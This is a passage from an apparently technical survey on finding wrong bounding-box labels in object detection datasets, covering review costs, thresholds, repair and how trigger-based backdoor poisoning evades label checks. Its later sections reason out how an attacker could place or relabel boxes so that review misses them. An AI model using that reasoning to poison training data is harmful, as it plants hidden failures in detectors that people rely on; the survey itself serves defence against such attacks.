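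A better score can't recover these errors, because a pedestrian without a prediction never gets on the list. The researchers therefore attribute the missed errors more to the detectors than to the scoring methods.

The scoring methods added little. MetaDetect, which trains a second model to estimate whether each prediction is correct, improved on YOLOX's own confidence but did worse than Cascade R-CNN's. ObjectLab did much worse than plain confidence, probably because the researchers had removed its 0.95 confidence threshold, which would have left very few candidates to review.

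### The cost of checking a box

Drawing one box took 44 seconds of annotators' time on average, or 93 seconds when annotators marked people with points first. A detector's predictions avoid this cost, but people still have to judge what each box contains:

| Review | Answers per box | Seconds per box |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it a pedestrian?" | 11 | 38 |
| "Is it a real human?" and "What is the activity?" | 22 | 57 |
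| The same two questions, with more answers for disputed boxes | 33 | 78 |
| Full procedure for the reference labels | 48 | 125 |

Most of the detector-based methods found 150 to 200 of the 330 errors in no more time than the fastest manual re-annotation. Reviewing flags is therefore an efficient way to find about half of the errors, but it can't replace a full search for the rest.

Review based on the single question "Is it a pedestrian?" also introduced several hundred new errors, judged against the reference labels. Penquitt and colleagues (2025) found that low-quality review added more errors than it removed.

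Having too few answers is part of the problem. With 11 answers to one question, the 95 percent confidence interval for the probability was 0.41 wide on average, compared with 0.24 for the full procedure. If a box's true probability is near the threshold, whether it is kept depends on chance. Most people would agree about a pedestrian in full view, so review errors probably occur mainly with small and half-hidden pedestrians, which the original annotators also had trouble with.

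### The same comparison on four datasets

Penquitt and colleagues (2026) extended the re-annotation to nearly all classes in KITTI and to three other datasets. These are the differences they found between the original labels and the new ones:

| Dataset | Missing | Misaligned | Wrong class | Missing, clear and at least 40 pixels tall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 16,219 | 7,736 | 254 | 2,685 |
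| KITTI | 22,710 | 7,167 | 1,026 | 961 |
| Pascal VOC | 3,654 | 2,210 | 52 | 761 |
| Cityscapes | 5,249 | 2,385 | 85 | 2,229 |

Some of these are deliberate annotation choices. COCO's annotators were allowed to draw one large box around a crowd, and KITTI's annotators deliberately left objects in "Don't Care" regions unlabeled. Excluding those regions reduces the number of missing boxes in KITTI's training portion from 17,371 to 4,933.

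Wrong classes make up at most about 3 percent of the differences in any of the four datasets, compared with a quarter of the errors injected by Schubert and colleagues. Comparing the old and new boxes may undercount wrong classes, because it registers them only where the two boxes have an IoU above 0.7. When experts judged samples of the original boxes directly, they found clearly wrong classes on 1.4 to 3.9 percent of them.

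Two methods, the loss check and ranking unmatched predictions by confidence, have been tested on both injected and natural errors in the same datasets. The injected-error results come from Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues, and the natural-error results come from the 2026 benchmark.

| Method | Dataset | F1, injected | F1, natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Pascal VOC | 43.8% | 44.1% |
| Confidence | COCO | 51.4% | 43.5% |
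| Loss | Pascal VOC | 22.5% | 9.6% |
| Loss | COCO | 25.8% | 19.2% |

Confidence ranking did about as well on natural errors in VOC as on injected ones, while the loss check's score fell by more than half. But the studies also differ in other ways. The 2026 benchmark used different detectors and reports the best threshold for each method, which favors the natural column. In this test, COCO had about two thirds as many natural errors as original boxes, so rarity can't explain the low scores.

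In the 2026 benchmark, the loss check used a detector that was weak on everyday photographs. Its mAP on VOC was 23, compared with 75 for Grounding DINO, which supplied the predictions for the confidence ranking. On KITTI, the loss check had the stronger detector, with an mAP of 54 to Grounding DINO's 25. Even so, the loss check's F1 there was only 22.9 percent, compared with 59.3 percent for confidence ranking.

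Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues trained a network on artificial errors. Its precision fell from 42 percent on injected errors to 19 percent on natural ones in VOC, and from 51 to 41 percent in COCO, even though they used a stricter threshold for the natural errors.

### Why natural errors are harder to find

Random deletion can only remove boxes that annotators drew, so each deleted box belonged to an object that somebody noticed and could outline. A detector has usually trained on many similar labeled objects. Naturally missing boxes belong to objects that annotators overlooked or left out.

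The objects with missing boxes are mostly small. About 80 percent of the missing boxes in COCO were less than 40 pixels tall, as were two thirds in VOC and 95 percent in KITTI. Many of the objects are also partly hidden. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes a separate correction of 97 KITTI images that added 430 boxes to the original 566. The images with the most additions showed dense traffic with many partly hidden vehicles, and one of them gained 15 boxes.

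Even careful annotators overlook such objects. When Penquitt and colleagues (2026) re-annotated COCO images, several people searched each image, yet 3,057 original boxes had no counterpart in the new labels. Reviewers decided that 2,037 of these boxes marked real objects, which the re-annotation had missed.

Detectors learn to miss the kinds of objects that annotators often leave unlabeled. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 nearby pedestrians, all labeled, and 200 distant ones, of which annotators labeled 50. Deleting 5 percent of the boxes at random removes about 50 nearby pedestrians and two or three distant ones. Since 95 percent of the nearby pedestrians keep their boxes, a detector still predicts them confidently, and its predictions reveal the deleted boxes. But annotators labeled only a quarter of the distant pedestrians, so a detector that learned this frequency would give them a confidence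 of about 0.25, below the usual cut-off of 0.5, and their missing boxes would go undetected.

KITTI shows this effect. When Penquitt and colleagues (2026) tested YOLOv8, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, its mAP was 74.7 against those labels and 26.7 against the new ones. The mAP of Grounding DINO, which they had not trained on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. The trained detector had learned which objects KITTI's annotators leave out, including those in "Don't Care" regions. This probably also explains why confidence ranking with Grounding DINO beat the loss check on KITTI. Held-out predictions would not fix this, because the annotators' habits are the same in every part of the dataset.

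Natural class errors have patterns too. Annotators mix up classes that look alike or have unclear boundaries between them, whereas a random change of class can turn a car into a traffic light. Tkachenko and colleagues found COCO images in which the same animals had boxes for both "cow" and "sheep". They also found sport utility vehicles labeled "car" in some images and "truck" in others, and various street signs labeled "stop sign". Such labels give a detector no consistent rule to learn, so its predictions are weak evidence that any one label is wrong.

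Finally, natural errors come in a different mix from injected ones. Very few are wrong classes, which the loss check detects best, and many are misaligned boxes, which it detects worst. In COCO, misaligned boxes make up about a third of the differences.

### Where deliberate corruption would fall

None of these studies tested boxes corrupted by an attacker, so the following is inference. It applies only to corruption without a common pattern that a detector could learn.

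Boxes that an attacker deletes carelessly should be easier to catch than natural errors. An attacker who removes the boxes of pedestrians in full view creates the same errors as a random injection, and a detector trained on the remaining labels will usually predict the missing people with high confidence. A reviewer can also easily see that a pedestrian has no box.

Deleted boxes of small, distant or half-hidden people should be about as hard to detect as natural errors. The detector may predict nothing where the boxes were, and reviewers may disagree about the few cases it flags. A reviewer who finds a deletion also has little reason to suspect an attack, because honest annotators leave out many similar people. However, these deletions are less useful to the attacker, since they mostly teach the detector to miss people it would often have missed anyway.

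A reviewer can immediately reject an inserted "person" box on clear asphalt, but the check has to flag it first. Such a box can be hard to find among the loss check's false flags, which made up 177 of its top 200 in VOC, and ObjectLab doesn't penalize it at all. So even a carelessly inserted box can escape review in a dataset of varied everyday photographs.

A careful attacker would insert boxes that imitate natural superfluous ones, which are uncommon. When Penquitt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the original boxes that had no counterpart in the new labels, they rejected 1,020 in COCO and 54 in VOC. Sieberichs and colleagues found that many KITTI boxes without a visible object were around something completely hidden. An attacker could therefore put a small "person" box behind a parked van, where a pedestrian might be standing out of sight. The detector would predict nothing there, so the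 loss check could still flag the box, but a reviewer with a single photograph could not prove it wrong.

Careless relabeling is probably the easiest corruption to catch. Labeling pedestrians "bus" contradicts almost every other pedestrian label in the dataset, and natural class errors are rare enough that the added ones stand out. Comparison with new labels found only 254 wrong classes in COCO's 5,000 re-annotated images, so a few hundred careless changes would double the total. Changing vans to "car" or large cars to "truck" should be as hard to detect as natural class errors, because the detector's predictions are already uncertain near the border between these classes and reviewers may accept either label.

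An attacker who shifts boxes can be less careful. Small random shifts are already hard for label checks to detect, and misaligned boxes are common enough in all four re-annotated datasets that a few more would not stand out.

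## Thresholds, human review and repair

A label check produces a ranked list of boxes, and someone then has to decide how far down the list to go and what to do with each box.

### The cost of false flags

Suppose a dataset has one million boxes and an attacker has poisoned 0.5 percent of them. Chachuła and colleagues found that CLOD catches nearly 80 percent of inserted, relabeled and shifted boxes at a false positive rate below 10 percent. Rates of exactly 80 and 10 percent would give these totals:

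| | Boxes | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Correct | 995,000 | 99,500 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 103,500 |

Precision is 3.9 percent, or about 25 false flags for each correct one. In the KITTI study by Penquitt and colleagues (2025), eleven people took a combined 38 seconds to answer one question about a box. At that pace, reviewing the flags takes about 1,090 hours and leaves 1,000 poisoned boxes in the dataset.

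In the re-annotation of four datasets by Penquitt and colleagues (2026), eleven answers took 16.5 to 21 seconds, which would reduce the total review time to between 470 and 610 hours. But those averages come from boxes that needed no more than eleven answers. A label check tends to flag ambiguous boxes, which got at least 22 answers and took 47 to 54 seconds. The annotators worked in India and earned €4.50 an hour. At that wage, 1,090 hours would cost about €4,900, so a company could afford the review even though most of it would be wasted.

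The 80 percent detection rate is the least reliable number in this calculation because it comes from errors injected at random. A check may catch far less poison that follows a rule. Reviewers would still face 99,500 false flags even if the check caught no poison.

CLOD catches the same share of deleted boxes only at a higher false positive rate, about 30 percent, so every million predictions with no given box would add about 300,000 false flags.

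The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.4 percent, with recall unchanged, for half the flags in the example to be poisoned boxes. Some of the "false" flags would be natural errors, which are worth fixing but make poison harder to recognize.

### Choosing a threshold

The simplest rule is a **fixed review budget**. Schubert and colleagues reviewed the top 200 flags in each dataset, and Cleanlab's tutorial recommends starting with the lowest-scoring images when time is short. In the example, 100 hours would cover about 9,500 flags. If poison were spread evenly through the flagged boxes, reviewers would find about 370 of the 5,000 poisoned boxes. They would find more with a good ranking, and fewer if hard but correct boxes were at the top. The budget limits review time but doesn't show how many wrong boxes lie further down the ranking.

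With a **fixed score** cut-off, the review workload depends on the dataset. The cut-off of 0.039 that Chachuła and colleagues chose for CLOD flags 25,144 boxes in COCO but only 878, or 0.4 percent, of the boxes in their Waymo sample. At 38 seconds per box, review would take about 265 hours for COCO and 9 hours for Waymo.

A **threshold per class** accounts for a detector being better at some classes than others. Tkachenko and colleagues suggest two alternatives to ObjectLab's fixed confidence threshold of 0.95: a separate threshold for each class, or one based on a calibration curve, which compares the detector's confidence with how often it is right. Cleanlab's code applies a separate factor to the thresholds for overlooked, badly located and swapped boxes. Separate thresholds can keep a common class or type of error from filling the whole list, but heavy corruption of a class can still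 distort its threshold.

The owner can also set the threshold from an **estimated error rate**, flagging as many boxes as they estimate are wrong. Sieberichs and colleagues do this for each class. The method suits errors that are common enough to measure. Suppose 5 percent of boxes have natural errors and the owner has people check 1,000 boxes at random. The 95 percent confidence interval is then about plus or minus 1.4 percentage points, almost three times the 0.5 percent that the attacker added, so the estimate would look normal with or without the poison.

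The best threshold also depends on which errors matter to the owner. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) ranked Grounding DINO's unmatched predictions on KITTI by confidence. The best threshold gave a precision of 57 percent and a recall of 62 percent when all errors were counted, but 20 and 49 percent when only clear errors at least 40 pixels tall were counted. MetaDetect did much worse than plain confidence on the full set of errors but better on the clear ones, with an F1 of 41 percent against 29. An owner who mainly wants to find unlabeled pedestrians in full view might therefore choose a different check from one who wants every distant figure labeled.

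### Ranking boxes or ranking images

When a single box is flagged, the reviewer only has to check that box. Reviewing a flagged image takes longer, because the reviewer has to check every box in it and search for missing ones, but it can turn up several errors at once.

Tools such as Cleanlab's *filter* module flag an image if even one box appears wrong, so a correctly labeled image is more likely to be flagged if it has many boxes. If each correct box independently has a 10 percent chance of a false flag, a correctly labeled image with 7 boxes, about the average in COCO, has a 52 percent chance of being flagged. With 23 boxes, the average in the Waymo sample, the chance is 91 percent. Averaging the box scores avoids this, but one wrong box then has little effect on the score of an image with many correct ones.

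Penquitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether an image score could improve a ranking of boxes. They multiplied the confidence of each unmatched prediction by 1 minus the ObjectLab score of its image, which moved predictions in suspicious images up the ranking. With Grounding DINO, average precision fell from 59.7 to 30.0 percent on KITTI and from 38.2 to 21.0 percent on COCO. With Cascade R-CNN, a weaker detector, average precision on COCO rose slightly, from 13.5 to 15.6 percent. Box rankings are therefore the better default, at least for missing boxes, which made up most of the errors in this test. They also suit attacks that change one box per image, because nothing else in such an image is wrong.

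### How the review itself goes wrong

Reviewers tend to agree with the class they are shown. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) measured this by collecting some answers with a proposed class and some without. For COCO's kitchen objects, the proposal raised the share of annotators who chose that class by an average of 16.8 percentage points. The increase was 7.0 points on Pascal VOC, and KITTI showed no bias. A statistical correction reduced the increase for kitchen objects to 7.2 points.

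When reviewers check relabeled boxes, showing them the given class biases them toward the attacker's label, while showing them the detector's class biases them toward its mistakes. Asking for the class without a suggestion avoids both biases, though choosing from a long list is probably slower.

Reviewers who see a whole image also need to know where to look. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, 120 people corrected a detector's boxes on driving images. Without guidance, they mostly adjusted boxes that already fitted well and left the uncertain ones alone. Coloring each box's edges by the detector's uncertainty about their position reversed this pattern. It raised the corrected boxes' average IoU with carefully redrawn ones from 88.3 to 89.0 percent and cut the time per image from 26.7 to 24.8 seconds.

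The gain is small, and the colors have a security drawback. People who saw them were less likely to change boxes to which the detector gave high confidence. A detector that has learned a poisoned pattern may give high confidence to incorrect boxes.

### Random audit

An owner can also ignore the scores and review images at random. If a share *r* of the images contains an altered box, the chance that *n* randomly chosen images include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 95 percent gives the sample sizes below. The last column assumes 27 seconds per image, roughly the time in the study of uncertainty colors.

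| Altered images | Sample if reviewers always recognize the corruption | Sample if they recognize half | Time for the first sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 27 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2.2 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 22 hours |

These numbers hold no matter what the attacker knows about the label check, because the draw does not depend on any score. But the attacker must not be able to predict the draw, so the owner should make the draw after the labels arrive.

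If the million boxes in the earlier example were spread over 100,000 images, with at most one poisoned box in each, 5 percent of the images would be altered. Half an hour of random review would probably find at least one of them, while working through the flags would take 1,090 hours. The attacker could make the audit harder by putting the poisoned boxes in fewer images. With ten in each of 500 images, only 0.5 percent of the images would be altered, and reviewers would need a random sample of 598 images.

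A random sample of 59 images would contain about three altered ones on average, so correcting them would remove almost none of the poison. Finding them can still give the owner a reason to reject a contractor's delivery or investigate further. Reviewing the flagged boxes is a way to find the altered boxes themselves. A random sample can also include boxes that the check did not flag, so the owner can use it to estimate how much the check misses.

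An audit is weakest at recognizing corruption, because a reviewer may log a deleted box as an ordinary oversight. Searching for missing objects also takes longer when there are many classes. In the re-annotation by Penquitt and colleagues (2026), one annotator needed about 3.5 seconds per class to search a KITTI image and 2.5 seconds per class to search a COCO image. A full search therefore took about 24 seconds per image for KITTI's seven classes and more than three minutes for COCO's 80.

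### Repairing a box

Each repair can do damage if the flag was false:

| Repair | Suited to | Effect if the original label was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the box | Deleted box | Inserts a box where there is no object |
| Remove the box | Inserted box | Deletes a true box |
| Correct the class | Relabeled box | Relabels a correct box |
| Redraw the box | Shifted box | May loosen a good fit |
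| Mask the region | Cases that reviewers can't settle | Loses one good example |
| Drop the image | Images with several errors | Loses every good box in the image |

Restoring a missing box takes the most work, because the annotator must supply a position as well as a class. In the same study, annotators took 6 to 12 seconds on average to draw or correct a box. Restoring boxes can also create duplicates, for example when one person marks a vehicle as a car and another marks it as a van. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) had experts compare pairs of overlapping boxes, starting with the highest IoU, until they found few further duplicates.

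With masking, the image stays in the dataset but the training software computes no loss in the disputed region, so the detector learns neither that the region contains an object nor that it is background. KITTI's "Don't Care" regions can serve this purpose, and the label format in Cleanlab's tutorial has a separate list for boxes to ignore. Masking is sensible when reviewers disagree about a half-hidden pedestrian, but the training software has to support it. If the software doesn't read the ignore list, it treats the region as background, which has the same effect as deleting the box.

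Tkachenko and colleagues recommend either relabeling flagged images or excluding them. Exclusion is quick but discards many correctly labeled images when most flags are false. With ten boxes per image and a 10 percent false positive rate, about 65 percent of the correctly labeled images would have at least one false flag. Excluding them all would leave a much smaller dataset with few crowded scenes.

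Skipping human review is risky for the same reason. If a program automatically changed all 103,500 flagged boxes in the example, it could damage 99,500 correct ones, about 20 times as many as the attacker poisoned.

Automatic repair can still help when errors are common. In *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints*, Yu, Xuan and colleagues (2026) injected errors into 10 percent of the training labels in four datasets of crops and weeds. Their program used CLOD to sort suspicious boxes by type of error. It removed boxes that had no matching prediction, replaced wrong classes and positions with the detector's predictions, and added a missing box if the detector's confidence was above 0.9. They did not change the validation labels, which are used to measure the detector's performance.

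On the first dataset, mAP at an IoU of 0.5 was 0.607 with the corrupted labels, 0.658 after the automatic repair and 0.696 with human-verified labels. The repair closed slightly more than half of the gap between corrupted and verified labels on all four datasets. How it compares with ObjectLab is unclear, because the mAP that Yu and colleagues list for their method in that comparison is identical to the mAP for human-verified labels.

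One round of repair is rarely enough. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, found that about 12 percent of the original labels in ImageNet were wrong. They argue that a dataset of that size can't realistically be annotated in one pass, because annotators discover errors and unclear class definitions only as they work. The dataset's owner should therefore keep the original labels and a record of every change, so that a later reviewer can undo a bad repair.

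### Did the repair help?

Chachuła and colleagues tested CLOD's suggestions by retraining Faster R-CNN on several versions of COCO and Waymo. In each version, they changed both the training and validation labels. They measured mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

| Labels | Boxes in COCO | COCO | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 million | 0.501 | 0.548 |
| Revised by people | 1.12 million | 0.492 | 0.415 |
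| With CLOD's suggestions | 4.09 million | 0.610 | 0.774 |
| With only the suggestions that matched the revised labels | 1.00 million | 0.572 | 0.554 |

The suggestions gave the highest scores on both datasets, but Faster R-CNN had also made the predictions they were based on. If it mistakes posters for pedestrians, CLOD suggests "person" boxes on posters, and these enter both the training and validation labels. The new detector then learns to predict pedestrians on posters, and those predictions count as correct because they match the validation labels. The score rises even though the detector has become worse at finding pedestrians.

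The box counts suggest that something like this happened. COCO went from about 7 boxes per image to 33, while the human revision reached only 9. Chachuła and colleagues describe applying the best 20 percent of the suggestions, yet the 3.2 million added boxes equal about 81 percent of the 3.94 million predictions in their timing test on COCO. Many of the added boxes were probably weak predictions that a human reviewer would have rejected. The human revisions lowered the scores, so a higher score here doesn't necessarily mean better labels.

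Chachuła and colleagues acknowledge that using the same model for both steps could explain the result, and they call for tests with two different architectures. Such tests would help, although different detectors can make the same mistakes. They changed the validation labels because, if a repair adds many small boxes to the training labels alone, detections of those objects will count as false positives against the old validation labels.

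The same problem arises when people make the corrections. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) trained three detectors on KITTI's original labels and on their own new labels. Training on the new labels instead of the originals lowered mAP by 36 to 44 points measured against the original labels, and raised it by 28 to 34 points measured against the new ones. On Cityscapes, where the two sets of labels differ less, Faster R-CNN improved on both measures, by 0.7 and 1.5 points. Penquitt and colleagues note that an independent comparison would need a third set of annotations or a different task.

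## Poisoned boxes tied to a trigger

The checks described so far rely on wrong boxes being exceptions. An attacker who plants a backdoor makes the wrong boxes follow a rule, and an auditing detector trained on the same data can learn that rule, as the attacker intends the final detector to.

No published study seems to have run a label check on detection labels poisoned this way. How well the checks would work can therefore only be inferred from how they compute their scores, how backdoored detectors behave on test images, and the results of image classification experiments.

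### What published attacks do to the labels

Chan and colleagues inserted, relabeled and deleted boxes in Pascal VOC and COCO, with "person" as the target class. For relabeling, they placed a trigger either on each object or only in the corner of the image, and the resulting labels were the same in both cases.

In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) deleted the boxes of randomly chosen COCO objects of any class by setting each box's width and height to zero. They measured the damage as the drop in mAP on objects carrying the trigger.

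In two other studies, the attacker trains the detector and hands over only the finished model. In *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection*, Shin (2024) deleted, relabeled or inserted boxes during training on Pascal VOC. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary mug as the trigger and trained on COCO.

| Attack | Change to the labels | Poison rate | Result with the trigger |
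|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, insertion | One "person" box added at the trigger | 10% of images | 95–98% success |
| Chan and colleagues, relabeling, trigger on each object | Every box becomes "person" | 30% of images | 59–88% success |
| Chan and colleagues, relabeling, one trigger per image | Every box becomes "person" | 30% of images | 47–76% success |
| Chan and colleagues, deletion | All "person" boxes removed | 20% of images | 55–80% success |
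| Luo and colleagues, deletion | Boxes of random objects shrunk to nothing | 5% | mAP falls from 35–39 to 8–14 |
| Shin, deletion | Boxes of triggered objects removed | Not given | 98–99.9% success |
| Shin, relabeling | Triggered objects become "person" | Not given | 95–97% success |
| Shin, insertion | "Person" box added at the trigger | Not given | 87–95% success |
| Liu and colleagues, relabeling | All boxes get one class, or each moves to the next class in a list | 30% | 83–85% success |
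| Liu and colleagues, deletion | Boxes of one class or of all classes removed | 70% | 98–99.8% success |
| Liu and colleagues, insertion | Boxes of a chosen or random class added | Not given | 99.7–100% success |

The success rate is usually the share of triggers or triggered objects for which the detector misbehaves as intended. Papers count successes differently, so their figures are only roughly comparable. For relabeling with a chosen class, for example, Liu and colleagues count an image as a success if at least one object in it changes class, while Chan and colleagues count individual objects.

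A customer who buys a detector from the kind of supplier that Shin or Liu and colleagues describe never sees the labels, so they cannot check them. Such a supplier can also use a poison rate of 70 percent, which would be hard to miss if the customer could inspect the dataset.

The poisoning rates in the study by Chan and colleagues are also high. If 10 percent of the images are altered, a random sample of 29 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered image. At 20 percent, a sample of 14 is enough, and at 30 percent, a sample of 9. A reviewer would be unlikely to miss a street scene in which the cars, the bus and the traffic light are all labeled "person".

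Some of these changes would show up even without a detector. A search for boxes with no area would find every box that Luo and colleagues altered, provided the file still lists them. The false "person" boxes in the tests by Chan and colleagues all measure 30 by 60 pixels. If the training boxes share that size, a chart of box sizes would reveal them. When every box in 30 percent of the images becomes "person", each other class loses about 30 percent of its boxes.

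Simply deleting boxes leaves fewer traces. Luo and colleagues argue that such deletions would pass human inspection because annotators often miss objects, and the re-annotation of COCO supports this claim. Deleting 5 percent of COCO's roughly 886,000 boxes would remove about 44,000. If the training images have natural omissions at the same rate as the 5,000 re-annotated images, they already lack about 380,000 boxes, including about 63,000 for clearly visible objects at least 40 pixels tall.

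A label check cannot detect attacks that leave the annotations correct. *Attacking by Aligning* reports a success rate above 92 percent for one such attack, which alters only 5 percent of the training images.

### How a consistent rule reverses the loss ranking

Suppose some cars in a dataset have a certain sticker, and an attacker has relabeled 90 percent of those cars "person". A well-fitted detector learns these frequencies, so for a car with the sticker it gives "person" a probability of 0.9 and "car" 0.1. The loss is then −ln(0.9), or 0.105, for the attacker's label and −ln(0.1), or 2.303, for the true label.

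A check that ranks boxes by loss would therefore put the correctly labeled cars at the top of the list and the poisoned ones near the bottom. Automatic repair would make things worse by changing the remaining 10 percent to "person", which would leave no exceptions to the attacker's rule.

The ranking depends on the share of triggered cars that carry the attacker's class:

| Share with the attacker's class | Loss of the attacker's label | Loss of the true label |
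|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.303 | 0.105 |
| 30% | 1.204 | 0.357 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 |

In this simple case, the two losses are equal at 50 percent. At that point, the loss check stops working and the detector starts to prefer the attacker's class, so the backdoor begins to work.

A trigger breaks the first assumption of Proposition 1, that every input is equally likely to have a wrong class, even when the poison rate for the whole dataset is low. A hundred relabeled boxes in a million are only 0.01 percent of the data, but they can be 90 percent of the cars with the sticker.

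A pattern that the attacker pastes into images normally appears nowhere else, so close to 100 percent of its appearances come with poisoned boxes, and the loss on those boxes can fall almost to zero. If the trigger is an everyday object, such as an umbrella, the share depends on how much of the data the attacker labels. A contractor who annotates the whole dataset can change the labels around every umbrella, but one who annotates a tenth of it can change them around only about a tenth of the umbrellas. In that case, the unaltered labels around the other umbrellas would keep the loss on the altered ones high, but they would also keep the detector from learning the rule.

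The same arithmetic applies to deleted and inserted boxes. If 90 percent of the pedestrians with the sticker have no box, the detector gives such a pedestrian an objectness of about 0.1. The pedestrians without boxes are treated as background and have a loss of 0.105 each, while the few who still have boxes have a loss of 2.303 each.

All of this assumes that the detector can distinguish triggered objects from others. A detector that ignores the sticker gives all cars the same probabilities. If one car in a thousand is labeled "person", each of those labels gets a loss of about 6.9 and ranks at the top of the list. A small auditing detector, or one that stops training early, might therefore catch poison that a stronger one has learned. Nobody has established how often this happens with detectors, and a weak detector also raises more false flags.

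### Held-out predictions repeat the rule

If a dataset contains 100 poisoned images and the owner splits it at random into five parts for cross-validation, each part gets about 20 of them. The copy of the detector that checks one part trains on the other four, which contain about 80 poisoned images, and can learn the attacker's rule from them. With ten parts, each copy would train on about 90 poisoned images.

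If 80 poisoned images are too few to teach the rule, 100 are probably too few to plant a reliable backdoor in the final detector. The check will therefore probably miss most attacks that succeed.

The test results of Chan and colleagues suggest what such predictions would look like. Their detectors were trained on poisoned data and then run on new images containing the trigger. A copy of the detector in cross-validation is in the same situation. The table applies the CLOD and ObjectLab formulas to the confidences that Chan and colleagues report for successful attacks.

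| Poisoned box | Average confidence on triggered images | CLOD score | ObjectLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted | Above 0.95 for the false "person" | Above 0.96 | Finds a matching prediction |
| Relabeled | Above 0.86 for the attacker's class | Above 0.89 | Finds a matching prediction |
| Deleted | Below 0.22 for the real person | Above 0.16 | Ignores predictions this weak |

A low CLOD score marks a label as suspect. An inserted box on empty road scores 0.04 without a backdoor, but a backdoor would make the inserted and relabeled boxes score as high as correct ones.

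The backdoor suppresses the confident predictions that CLOD needs to detect deleted boxes. Without the trigger, the same detectors found people with an average confidence above 0.75, which would give a deleted box a CLOD score below 0.08. The trigger lowers the confidence to less than 0.22, so the deleted box scores between 0.16 and 0.2, as do millions of other weak predictions. If the detector predicts nothing, the predictions match the labels and the deleted box gets no score.

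These averages leave out failed attacks, which are common for relabeling and deletion. On Pascal VOC, the best relabeling attack changed the predicted class of 88 percent of objects, so up to 12 percent of the relabeled boxes might still conflict with the predictions in cross-validation. On COCO, up to 41 percent might, although many of the failures there involved small objects that the detector didn't find. One minus the attack's success rate is a rough upper limit on the share of poisoned annotations that held-out predictions can expose.

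Flagging even a small share of the poisoned boxes could reveal the attack. If 12 percent of 1,000 poisoned boxes are flagged, a reviewer sees up to 120 images with the same odd pattern and the same wrong class. Reviewers who see one cropped box at a time, as crowd workers often do, would be less likely to notice the repetition, so someone should look at the flagged images together.

The owner can also split the dataset by source, keeping all the images from one contractor or uploader in the same part, just as the frames of a video are kept together. If all the poisoned images come from one source, the copy of the detector that checks them will have seen none of the poison. This requires no extra training if there are five or more sources of similar size, but it fails if the attacker contributes under several names or labels the whole dataset.

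### Evidence from poisoned image classifiers

The closest experiments are in image classification. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested label checks against FLIP, an attack that changes labels but not images. On CIFAR-10, changing 3 percent of the labels is enough to make a classifier label almost all trucks that carry the trigger as deer. In another version of the attack, the classifier labels about 95 percent of dogs that carry the trigger as cats.

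They ran one neighbor check on the same poisoned labels several times, and changed only the network that supplied the embeddings. For the dog-to-cat attack, the check's AUROC was:

- 0.546 with a classifier trained on the poisoned labels
- 0.967 with DINOv2, which had never seen any of the labels
- 0.995 with a classifier of the same design trained on the clean labels

The last figure explains the first. A classifier trained on this dataset produces excellent embeddings for finding wrong labels, as long as its training labels were clean. When it trains on poisoned labels, it learns to place the relabeled dogs among the cats, so their wrong label matches the labels of their neighbors.

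The training loss did better than the embeddings of the same poisoned classifier, with an AUROC of 0.757 for dog-to-cat and 0.893 for truck-to-deer, so the ranking did not reverse here. This is probably because FLIP's training images contain no trigger. The changed labels don't share a simple visible pattern, so the classifier has to fit many of them one by one, much like random errors. A box relabeled next to a visible trigger is closer to the sticker example.

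An AUROC of 0.757 is still of little practical use. Catching 90 percent of the changed dog-to-cat labels by filtering on loss would mean discarding 29,393 correctly labeled images out of 48,500. Comparing each image's DINOv2 embedding with the average embedding of every class would mean discarding only 2,082.

Dey and Islam also used each check to remove the same number of images, then retrained the classifier. With DINOv2 embeddings, confident learning, the method behind CLOD, had a slightly higher AUROC on dog-to-cat than the class-average check (0.959 against 0.951). But the attack succeeded 67 percent of the time after confident learning and 26 percent after the class-average check. Only the top-ranked images are removed, and fewer of confident learning's top-ranked images had changed labels, so retraining a model is a better way to test a check against backdoors than measuring its AUROC.

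*VDC* reports an experiment closer to BadDet. In some of the attacks it tests, the trigger is visible in the training images. It mixed roughly equal numbers of poisoned and accidentally wrong labels into CIFAR-10. Confident learning found 36 percent of the bad labels on average, compared with 85 percent when the dataset contained only random errors. Slightly more than half of the bad labels in the mixture were random, so it could have reached 36 percent without finding any poisoned ones. The study doesn't report the two kinds separately, so it is only a guess that confident learning missed the poisoned labels, but that would fit the idea that checks built for accidental errors miss labels that follow a rule.

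### An auditing detector trained on trusted data

The most direct remedy is to train the auditing detector on labels the attacker could not have altered, such as those from the owner's staff, an earlier dataset that passed review, or a public collection with the same classes. That detector should not learn to respond to the trigger, so the checks can compare its predictions with the suspect labels as usual.

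A clean detector can reveal deleted boxes because it still detects the objects, even when they carry the trigger. When Luo and colleagues put their trigger on every object in the COCO test images, the mAP of a clean Faster R-CNN fell only from 37.4 to 35.2. Chan and colleagues found that their trigger made fewer than 5 percent of objects vanish when the detector had no backdoor. If an attacker removed a pedestrian's box, a clean detector would therefore make a confident prediction with no matching label, as it would after a random deletion.

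**Inserted boxes** have no matching prediction. If the trusted detector finds no object in a box that contains only road and a small printed pattern, the loss check and CLOD both give the box a suspicious score. Correct boxes around objects the detector doesn't recognize also get suspicious scores, so the inserted box may not stand out. ObjectLab would not flag it.

**Relabeled boxes** should be the easiest to find. The detector predicts "car" with high confidence where the label is "person", and the two losses in the sticker example return to their normal order.

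With a trusted detector, poisoned boxes tied to a trigger are at best about as easy to find as random errors, so deleted boxes for small or half-hidden objects would often still go undetected.

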